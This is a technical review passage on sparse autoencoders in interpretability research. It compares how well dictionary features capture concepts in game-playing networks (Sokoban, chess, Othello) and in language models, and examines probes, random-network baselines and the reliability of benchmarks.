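To account for offsets in the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues shifted each channel's labels by up to two squares in each direction (25 combinations) and kept the shift that best predicted the activations. They then checked the results by eye. Taking the best of 25 attempts will slightly inflate a weak label's score, but it can't raise a score from near zero to 0.98 by chance.

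Such offsets do the network little harm, because later filters can shift the information back. The filters that first process the board may even make them more likely, because these filters are four squares wide and so have no central square.

The way a label is worded can create the same problem. Bush and colleagues labeled each square with the move that will next bring the character onto it, and compared this label with one giving the move that will next take the character off it. When the character walks right from square A to square B, both labels describe the same step, but the first places it at B and the second at A. Single-square probes decoded the first label moderately better. Neither label describes the game more correctly, and a researcher who tried only the second would have underestimated how clearly the network represents its plan.

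### A quantity that no single square holds

Shifting the labels doesn't help with a quantity that depends on the whole board. Besides choosing a move, the Sokoban network estimates one such quantity, the value of the current position, which is the total reward expected from that point on. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this estimate from different parts of the activations.

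| What the probe received | Variance in value explained, by layer |
|---|---|
| Every square | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| One square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

The strong result for averages suggests how the network computes value. Each step costs 0.1 reward, so the value depends largely on how many steps remain. If aₛ is 1 when the character's planned path includes square s and 0 otherwise, then roughly

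value ≈ k − 0.1 Σₛ aₛ

where k is the reward for the boxes still to be placed. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes are indirectly counting the squares on the path, and the later study suggests that the network does the same.

Suppose a square has identical activations in two levels, but the planned path covers 12 squares in one and 30 in the other. The penalties for the remaining steps total 1.2 in the first level and 3.0 in the second. A feature computed from that square alone must have the same strength in both, so it can't represent the difference. Adding features or training longer wouldn't help, because the dictionary receives the same input from that square in both levels.

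The single-square probes still explain a fair amount of the variance, perhaps because the shortcut between squares carries board-wide averages to each of them. A feature could capture that part. The rest is still present in the dictionary's features taken over the whole board. If a "planned path" feature has a strength of 1 on every square of the path, its average over the 100 squares is 0.12 in the first level and 0.30 in the second. A researcher could recover the value from such averages, but only if they thought to compute them.

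The obvious alternative is to train a dictionary on all the squares at once, using vectors of 3,200 numbers for one layer. The whole-board probes show that some direction in that space tracks value closely, but an SAE might not learn it. Value is relevant on every board, so a feature for it would almost always be active, and adding one would do little to improve an SAE that already reconstructs the path channels.

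A whole-board dictionary would also lose the main advantage of a convolutional network, that each channel means the same thing at every square. A single-square dictionary needs four features for the directions a box can move, while a whole-board dictionary needs four for each of the 64 playable squares, or 256. The whole-board dictionary also gets one training example from each board instead of 100, and would need hundreds of active features per board to match the eight per square. It could also use fewer features by merging squares that often occur together, such as those along a straight path.

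The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Othello and chess also ran this last risk. The Sokoban SAEs did not, because they received only one square at a time. Square-by-square dictionaries for Leela avoid the risk for the same reason, although attention can bring information about other squares into each vector.

### Failure or redundancy

In the Sokoban experiment, everything the SAEs captured was already visible in the network's channels, which usually represented it slightly better. This may mean that dictionaries fail on agents, networks trained to act. But the network may also have been interpretable in its own units already, which left a dictionary little to improve.

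The probes support the second explanation. If the network had encoded the next move across several channels, a linear probe using all of them should have clearly beaten the best single channel. For left moves, the probe's F1 was 0.850 and the channel's was 0.851, and for right moves the scores were 0.922 and 0.917. No direction was much better than a single channel, so the dictionary could not have improved much on the channels.

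The network's design probably encourages this. In each layer, the output h comes from two other sets of numbers, o and c:

h = o × tanh(c)

The network applies this formula to each channel separately. Because tanh squashes large values, mixing the channels beforehand would change the result, so there is some advantage in using each channel for a separate purpose. Most operations on a transformer's main activation vector first multiply it by a learned matrix, which can undo any mixing. Individual numbers in that vector are therefore less likely to be meaningful on their own, and a dictionary is more useful there.

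Redundancy doesn't explain why the published features include none for the planned movement of boxes, even though the last layer has channels for pushes up, left and right, and these plans strongly affect the network's behavior. The dictionary may lack such features, or the researchers may have missed them, since they looked through the features by eye and had not yet identified the path channels. Now that the channels have labels, a program could check whether the SAEs contain matching features.

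Channels with high scores can also encode more than one thing. The later study lists the channel that detects targets with an F1 of 0.978 among those that combine several planned directions, so it presumably encodes more than the positions of targets. With 29 combined channels and 21 unlabeled ones, more than half of the network is still only loosely understood. A dictionary that separated the combined channels into individual directions would add something useful, and this would be a fairer test than rediscovering the clearest channels.

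The claim that dictionaries fail on agents is too broad. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* describes features that closely match an agent's individual moves. That agent produces its decisions as a sequence of tokens, and the SAE received one vector per decision, so the information didn't have to be gathered from a grid.

### Separating the architecture from the game

The best comparison would be between dictionaries for different architectures trained on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second network, a convolutional one with no memory between moves, but they trained no SAEs on it. A probe that combined all of this network's layers decoded the future directions of boxes with an F1 of 0.845, about as well as in the original network, but the best single layer reached only 0.639. The plan seems to be spread over layers, so an SAE trained on one layer would start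 with much less of it, even though the game is the same.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a dictionary on an older, convolutional version of Leela, also one square at a time. Each input joined the activations for the current position to those for a position a few moves later, from either the best line of play or a worse one. The loss pushed one group of features to represent what the two lines shared and another to represent how they differed.

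The results were weak. One feature seemed to respond to threats by a rook and another to the safety of pieces, but Poupart picked both by hand, based on their strongest activations. Of the features meant to capture what the lines shared, 153 were active less than 0.1% of the time. Across both groups, 177 features were active more than 10% of the time. A linear probe on all the features could barely distinguish the best lines from the worse ones, with an F1 of 0.578, even though the training loss explicitly rewarded this distinction.

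This looks more like failure than redundancy, but Poupart did not compare the features with the network's own channels. The channels might have been clearer, or the information might not have been available from single squares. The quality of a line of play depends on the whole board, so it could be out of reach for the same reason as value in Sokoban. Poupart also notes that features can mean different things for White and Black, which is the problem of relative encoding again and is unrelated to convolution.

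Convolution by itself doesn't make dictionaries redundant. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on a convolutional network that classifies photographs, using one position at a time, as in Sokoban. The SAEs found interpretable features, including curve detectors that earlier studies of individual neurons had missed. The network's own units were not enough here, probably because photographs require many more concepts than the network has channels, while a Sokoban square needs only a few.

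By contrast, maze-solving transformers handle a spatial task without convolution. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) trained SAEs on them because earlier researchers had struggled to edit the networks using probes. Looking for features that differed between mazes with and without a particular connection didn't work well at first, but decision trees then identified the features that showed whether each connection was present. The maze's layout therefore didn't prevent the dictionary from learning these features.

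These studies use different dictionaries and tests, so they can't isolate one cause, but they suggest that the Sokoban result has more to do with the network's separate channels and the small number of concepts it needs than with a general difference between games and language. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer might learn a different algorithm for Sokoban, and that their architecture might learn a different one for another game. Training the same kind of SAE on a Sokoban transformer would show whether the architecture or the game matters more. If its features were much clearer than its individual neurons, as the chess players found for the transformer version of Leela, the architecture would be the main reason dictionaries added so little here.

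## How language-model features fare under comparable tests

Almost anyone can read the text that activates a language-model feature, but judging a chess feature takes someone who can recognize tactics such as pins. Language models can also describe text features fairly well, although Lin and colleagues found them unreliable at describing Leela's chess features. Language-model features may therefore be as clear as game features and only lack an equally convenient set of correct answers to check them against.

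A program can also check some properties of text, such as which alphabet a character belongs to or which letter a word starts with. Bricken and colleagues checked a few features of their one-layer model this way. A feature they had identified with Hebrew had a correlation of only 0.55 with a computed measure of Hebrew script. This may be partly because a second feature fires on the first token of Hebrew characters that the tokenizer splits into two.

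Another case involved base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for it, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three activated more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Decoding a string is as objective as replaying a chess game, but few concepts in language can be checked this way.

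### Ratings by people and by language models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team score the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which was which. Because the strongest activations can look misleadingly clear, they divided each activation range into 11 intervals and sampled from all of them. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. They considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a guess.

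The chess players also rated Leela's features far above its neurons, so dictionaries evidently help in both settings. The two rating scales can't be compared, though. The language ratings come from a single rater who worked on the project. Weaker activations matched the features' names less well than stronger ones did.

Automated ratings cover more features than human ratings do. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude describe each feature and then predict from the description which tokens the feature makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

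Much more recent scores come from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. They built an agent that describes a feature, tests the description and revises it for up to ten rounds. For each test, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, then

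Input score = 2AB / (A + B)

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent.

The 91.4% partly reflects the method, because the agent revises its descriptions using the same kind of score that the researchers report. Its first drafts scored 82.1%. The researchers also tune the threshold for counting a feature as active separately for each description.

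A is close to recall, but B does not measure precision. As with Zhang's balanced samples, even a low false-alarm rate can make precision low when a concept is rare. The false-alarm rate on ordinary text is probably much lower than B suggests, because the near misses are harder. Even so, we can't compare 91.4% with the precision figures for Leela.

Liu and colleagues also described what each feature does to the model's output. Among features with reliable descriptions of both the text that activates them and their effect on the output, 70.7% had different meanings for the two. Their example is a feature that fires on words about cats and makes words such as "cute" more likely. A name based only on the activating text therefore often doesn't describe the feature's effect. This difference isn't necessarily a flaw, since the model's task is to predict what comes next. A chess feature for a threatened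 queen might likewise make queen moves more likely.

### Whether features fire on new examples

The closest counterpart to recall for language models is sensitivity, the probability that a feature fires on new text that resembles its known examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 snippets that activated each feature, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They did not give the model a written description of the feature, because a poor description could lower a good feature's score.

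They applied this to a dictionary with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters compared some of the texts that failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% for a control group of real examples, so most of the failures seem to be genuine.

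Most well-rated features therefore did fairly well, but only after Tian and colleagues had filtered out 79% of their original sample. They excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 snippets in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the snippets. The remaining features are probably simpler than average.

Sensitivity also differs from recall in that a narrow feature can have high sensitivity despite low recall. The feature in the earlier example detects about a quarter of the knights on f3. If it fires only when an unmoved pawn stands behind the knight, new positions modeled on its examples would include the pawn, and its sensitivity could be close to 1. If it fires on a random quarter of positions with a knight on f3, its sensitivity would be about 0.25. Recall for "knight on f3" is the same in both cases. The game studies' recall figures therefore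 can't distinguish a consistent but narrow feature from an erratic one, so a sensitivity test on chess positions would be a useful addition.

Features in language models do have erratic gaps, and one kind is easy to check with code. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight kinds of test, describes how a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them but miss an arbitrary 5%, which it calls feature absorption. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for the word "snake". Firing both features on "snake" would be redundant, because the word already implies its first letter. The dictionary can be sparser if the S feature doesn't fire there, so training can favor a feature for "starts with S, except for snake". The same pressure toward sparsity can merge Othello discs into groups.

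Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in almost every SAE design that Karvonen and colleagues tested for SAEBench. The partial exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail at once and got only slightly worse. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. But automated interpretability scores in SAEBench generally rose with dictionary size. Larger dictionaries seem to contain features that are easier to describe but less reliable as detectors.

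A feature can also fail because its description is too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in Gemma-2-9B described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences and 0.64 in sentences they had translated into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French one, so "the English phrase 'living room'" would be a better description.

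This resembles the ChessGPT features for check that stopped firing when researchers deleted the "+" sign. In both cases, the feature's label seemed right until someone changed the input's form but kept its meaning, though in chess a program can confirm that the position hasn't changed.

### Random networks

A good test of interpretability should give a low score to a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues examined such a network by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a new dictionary on it. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

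The difference is harder to detect in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. One version used the weights from before training, and others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens activated each feature.

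For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Randomized versions of the smaller models scored relatively lower, which fits the earlier one-layer result. In a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so it no longer had a consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance.

That control suggests where the high scores come from. Suppose a model's input vectors have a sparse structure, x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

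Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active but point in new directions, so an SAE could still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but experiments with tiny random networks suggested that these steps preserve sparse structure or even add to it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

Features from the randomized models are easy to describe because they mostly track single tokens. One feature in an untrained model fired on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. Another, in a randomized model, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A rater could name both features without learning anything about what a trained model computes.

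A separate measure did reveal a difference. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation on the examples that activate it most strongly. A feature that fires on only one token has H = 0. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, and some features had both a high H and a high interpretability score. H did not rise in later layers of the randomized models, whose features were simpler but as easy to describe as those of the trained models.

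By contrast, SAEs from a copy of ChessGPT with random weights did far worse on coverage than SAEs from the trained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that the data could explain the difference. Concepts in language are often rare, and this sparsity may correspond to meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The difference between the tests probably matters more. Coverage measures how well features capture the position of the pieces, which a random network mostly does not compute from the moves. A feature can do well on the automated scores if a language model can describe it, even if it only represents a single word. An untrained ChessGPT probably also has clear features for characters such as "+", which would do well on such a test.

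### Random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained network but prevents or limits learning in part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. With a frozen encoder, the patterns that features respond to stay random, and only the features' thresholds and output directions are learned.

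The researchers compared all three with normal SAEs on tests from SAEBench. One measures how well the single best feature identifies concepts such as a text's language or a person's profession. Another tests whether editing features can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, the edit might move Paris to Japan while people in Paris still speak French. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where 160 features are active at a time:

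| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5, the normal SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

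Saying that the fully random versions match normal SAEs overstates the results. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, barely better than that. At another layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the normal SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so a tie there is weak evidence about either kind of dictionary. The frozen encoder also did much worse on automated interpretability, where only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

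The soft-frozen version comes closest to normal training, but it is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector r can take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. The SAE can learn u freely. In Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction is therefore a lot of learning. The encoder can also learn when each feature should fire, which is what the interpretability score measures.

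Still, when the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, leaving much less room to learn, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and single-feature accuracy to 0.637. Across all layers, models and baselines, normal SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on the single-feature test and 20 of 30 on editing. The tests do detect some learning, but much less than one might infer from their scores. Running the same baselines on ChessGPT would show how much of its coverage score depends on learned features.

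### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features were all known. They made each example by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and average number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true feature directions. One found only 3, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real language models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

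One reason to expect dictionaries to do worse on language than on games is that most of the pieces and discs researchers look for are common, while language has many rare concepts. A dictionary could miss most of these concepts and still reconstruct the activations well. The features it did find might be clear and easy to name, but researchers would have no list of the ones it missed.

The artificial data may exaggerate the problem because it packs 32 features into each dimension. Heap and colleagues used two features per dimension in a similar experiment, and their SAEs recovered nearly all of the true directions when they had enough features and the right sparsity penalty. Othello's 192 board facts fit into OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions without crowding, though the network may also represent many other things in them. But 64 of those 192 facts are true at any moment, so the board is less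 sparse than the artificial data. Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, so it's unclear which of the two experiments resembles one more closely.

The TopK design's success also didn't carry over to real activations. In Gemma, random versions of TopK were about as competitive with normal TopK as random versions of the other designs were with their normal counterparts.

### Dictionaries and probes

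In chess and Othello, linear probes detect board facts far better than single dictionary features do. Probes usually do better in language models as well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They built each SAE probe by fitting a linear classifier to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

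They then imitated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. An SAE probe did best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On data that differed from the training examples, they were often worse than ordinary probes.

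An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from several tokens, which shows that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

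*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the researchers' previous ones. It also suggests that lower reconstruction loss may not make an SAE more useful. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data, and SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also required little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

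Dictionaries do better when compared with single neuron-like units. On SAEBench's single-feature test, all of the SAEs beat the best individual numbers in Gemma's activation vector, which scored 0.65 at layer 12. But the random frozen decoder also scored higher, at 0.692. On the editing test, Karvonen and colleagues report that a method trained with labels scored 0.87, well above the normal SAE's 0.720 in the table above.

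A dictionary that loses to a probe can still be useful, partly because the labels that the probe depends on can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found an SAE feature that often fired on ungrammatical sentences marked as correct. A vote among three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the feature matched the vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. But over all the examples, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate, and the researchers found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the labeling errors.

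### The results side by side

None of these pairs is like for like. The last column lists the main differences.

| Test | Game networks | Language models | Not like for like in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, features against neurons | Leela: mean 4.15 against 2.05 out of 5 | One-layer model: median 12 against 0 (Bricken and colleagues) | Rating scale, raters, model size, dictionary size, layer |
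| Precision and recall | Leela: from 100% and 100% (own pawns) to 88.0% and 1.7% (start of preferred move) | Gemma-2-2B: input score of 91.4% (Liu and colleagues); 94% of well-rated features fire on more than half of similar new texts (Tian and colleagues) | Measure, model size, layer, selection of features, who wrote the descriptions; dictionary size for the second language result |
| Trained against random network | Coverage of 0.48 against 0.11 in chess and 0.52 against 0.27 in Othello | Pythia-6.9B: overlapping description scores (Heap and colleagues) | Measure, model size, dictionary size, layer, selection of features, who wrote the concept list |
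| Dictionary against probe | F1 of 0.48 against 0.98 in chess and 0.52 against 0.99 in Othello | Gemma-2-9B: SAE probes win on 2.2% of datasets (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Measure, model size, dictionary size, layer, number of features per concept, who wrote the concept list |

In both games and language, dictionary features are much clearer than neurons (first row), and probes are better at detecting a concept that someone has already labeled (last row). The second row doesn't establish whether game features are more accurate, because Lin and colleagues chose which Leela features to list and wrote fixed rules for them, while the language studies sampled features more broadly but revised the descriptions or filtered the sample.

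The third row has the sharpest contrast. To find out whether it comes from the game or from the test, researchers could run the automated description test on both trained and random versions of ChessGPT. If the random version also scored well, the contrast would mostly reflect the choice of test.

Researchers could also give language models a test closer to the chess one, using facts that a program can compute but that depend on earlier text, such as how many brackets are still open. Features in a random network could not detect these facts simply by repeating the current token. If dictionaries from trained language models detected them much better than dictionaries from random ones, the game and language settings would look more alike than they do in the table.

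## What game results imply where there is no ground truth

Researchers can measure how much a dictionary misses in a board game, but not in ordinary text. If dictionaries miss about half of a list of exactly defined game concepts, one could infer that they probably miss even more in language models, where concepts are vague and the misses would go unnoticed.

The coverage scores of about 0.5 are averages for single features, and pooled features recover most of the board, so "miss about half" is too strong. A fact such as whether the player can give check is a better basis for the inference, because a probe recovers it well but neither single nor pooled features capture it.

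The game results also don't show whether dictionaries capture vague concepts less well than exact ones, because the facts they missed in chess and Othello were exactly defined, like those they captured. SAEs are trained without concept definitions, so exact rules help researchers grade a dictionary without directly improving it. They could improve it indirectly if they lead the network to store concepts more cleanly.

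The best-supported claim is that nobody would notice a missing concept. Suppose a concept matters for one token in 100,000, and a dictionary that lacks it raises the model's loss on that token by 1. The average loss then rises by 0.00001. If deleting the activations would raise the loss by 4, as in the earlier example, the missing concept lowers loss recovered by 0.00025 percentage points, which is far too little to detect.

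### Whether a board is the harder case

The main objection to the inference is that all 64 squares of a board have a state at once, while most concepts in language are absent from most texts. Sparse dictionaries rely on few features being active together, so games could be unusually hard for them, and they could do better on language.

Theory gives this some support. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of its examples, two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving 0.2 in the activation, and the SAE assigns 0.2 to one feature and 0 to the other. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that recovery is possible under certain conditions, including a cap on the number of features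 in each data point, which it calls essential.

These proofs don't clearly distinguish games from language. Cui and colleagues guarantee full recovery only in the limit where two or more features are almost never active at once, and a sentence, like a board position, is unlikely to meet that condition. Their example also depends on features that point in opposite directions being active together. "Mine on d3" and "theirs on d3" may well point in opposite directions, but they can't both be true of the same position.

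The game scores don't fit a simple version of the objection. An Othello board has about 35 discs on average, so about 27% of the 128 disc facts are true at once. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 piece facts are true, or about 4%. If this percentage determined coverage, coverage should be much higher in chess, but it is 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello. However, the number of true facts is similar in the two games, and a sparsity penalty depends on the number of active features, not on the percentage of features that are active.

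Artificial data suggest that the number of features active at once isn't decisive either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses activations generated from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active at a time, almost the same as the number of discs on an average Othello board. The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes, a much smaller gap than in chess or Othello.

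But their score is more lenient than coverage. It starts from each dictionary feature and finds the best-matching true feature, while coverage starts from each fact on the list. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, so at least 12,288 true features had no dictionary feature of their own, and these omissions do not lower the 0.88.

An easy way to test the density objection would be to score the existing ChessGPT dictionaries separately by the number of pieces on the board. In an endgame with five pieces, only five of the 768 piece facts are true. If coverage rose steadily as pieces left the board, density would be a likely cause of the low scores. Endgames are rarer than openings in the training data, though, so the test should compare facts that are about equally common.

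Another objection is that the game networks are small, which could make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. A small network probably represents fewer concepts, so a dictionary of 8,192 features has more room for each of them than it would in a large language model. But a small network may also learn some concepts poorly, as ChessGPT seems to have done with forks and pins.

OthelloGPT was trained on random games, which also limits what we can learn from it about dictionaries for more abstract ideas. But the random games probably don't explain the low coverage, since coverage was about as low for ChessGPT, which was trained on human games.

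### Choosing a dictionary without a list of concepts

Researchers often compare language-model dictionaries by their average number of active features and the loss recovered. In games, Karvonen and colleagues could check whether the dictionaries that score best on these measures also represent the board best.

Game results help with choosing how sparse a dictionary should be. As the number of active features grows, loss recovered rises steeply at first and then levels off. Coverage and board reconstruction were both best near the point where it starts to level off, and the researchers also found the features there easiest to interpret by hand.

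Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on sparsity and loss recovered, but the larger ones scored better on both board metrics. A tie on sparsity and loss recovered is therefore poor evidence that two language-model dictionaries have equally good features.

Better reconstruction can accompany worse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to explain what the earlier choices did not. These SAEs had the best reconstructions on the artificial data but poor F1 scores. When the researchers made the true features overlap more, reconstruction improved further while F1 fell.

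In their 2026 study of scaling, Xiao and Wilson show that which reconstruction is better can also depend on where one measures the error. A network's last step, the readout, multiplies its activations by a matrix to get a score for each possible output. The matrix stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction 100 times as much as another, errors of equal size in the activations produce 10,000 times as much squared error in the first direction after the readout.

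Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs before and after this stretch on three small language models, using three text datasets and two levels of sparsity. When they measured reconstruction before the stretch, the SAEs trained on unstretched data did better in all 18 settings, but when they measured it after the stretch, the SAEs trained on stretched data did better in 17. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking by changing where they measure reconstruction.

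Neither ranking shows which features are more useful. In all 18 settings, the best single direction of the readout matrix detected labels such as a text's topic or emotion better than the best feature of the SAEs trained before the stretch, by up to 0.18 AUROC. Training time also matters, since more training cut one SAE's reconstruction advantage from 0.0198 to 0.0016 in a smaller experiment.

SAEBench was meant to measure quality more directly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests by repeating them with different random seeds, following their scores during training, and comparing the scores with the truth on artificial data. These are some of the results:

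| SAEBench test | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.016 | Not testable |
| Editing one fact and preserving others | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Removing a bias, using 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Removing a bias, using 500 features | 0.086 | −0.64 |

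The last column compares scores with how closely each dictionary's directions match the true ones. In the bias test, a probe learns from skewed examples, such as data in which every doctor is male, and the researcher removes the features most associated with gender. When 500 features were removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even when only ten were removed, a dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using this test or a related one whose scores fell as SAEs trained for longer.

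In the previous section, Korznikov and colleagues' normal SAE beat the one with a frozen decoder by 0.029 on the single-feature test. That gap is smaller than Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035, so it could be chance if each score came from a single run, though Chanin measured the threshold on a different SAE.

Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable test of feature quality was a variant of the detection test that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

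The audit could not check automated descriptions against the truth, because the artificial activations have no accompanying text. With ChessGPT, researchers could have a language model describe the features from the game records, then check whether the dictionaries with the best description scores also have the best coverage.

### Substitutes for the board

Researchers can sometimes construct an approximate ground truth for a narrow language task, comparable to the board state in a game. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible for this completion and the information they track: the repeated name, the other name, and which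 of the two came first.

With these three attributes, Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary. The vector for "Mary is the recipient" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the overall average and the three vectors that apply to a sentence gives an approximation of its activation:

a ≈ average + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

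Subtracting Mary's vector and adding John's changes the recipient from Mary to John. The researchers checked that such edits had the right effect on the model, so the attributes are more than labels that happen to fit. They then tested whether they could make the same edits using SAE features.

The test doesn't require one feature per attribute, so it avoids the dispute over Othello squares. But it would be too easy to pass if any edit counted. An SAE with one feature for each complete combination of names and order, like the pair features in the two-square example, could pass by replacing everything at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

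The results depended on the SAE's design and training data. Among SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, the original design did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but Top-K SAEs were competitive with it. SAEs of the original design trained on general web text did worse still and failed to preserve the information the model needs for the task. Researchers normally use SAEs trained on general text, so the good Top-K results may not carry over to ordinary use.

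This method takes a lot of work for each task, and the sentences all follow a template. Someone must first discover the relevant attributes without using the SAE. Artificial data avoid these problems, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, or how much overlap and correlation, would make such data resemble a real language model.

Sparse dictionaries trained on robot models show that observing an agent does not provide the ground truth that a game's rules do. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained an SAE on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The model succeeded in 51.6% of its 500 attempts at ten simulated household tasks. It is clear whether each attempt succeeded, but no rule defines what the robot was doing when a feature became active.

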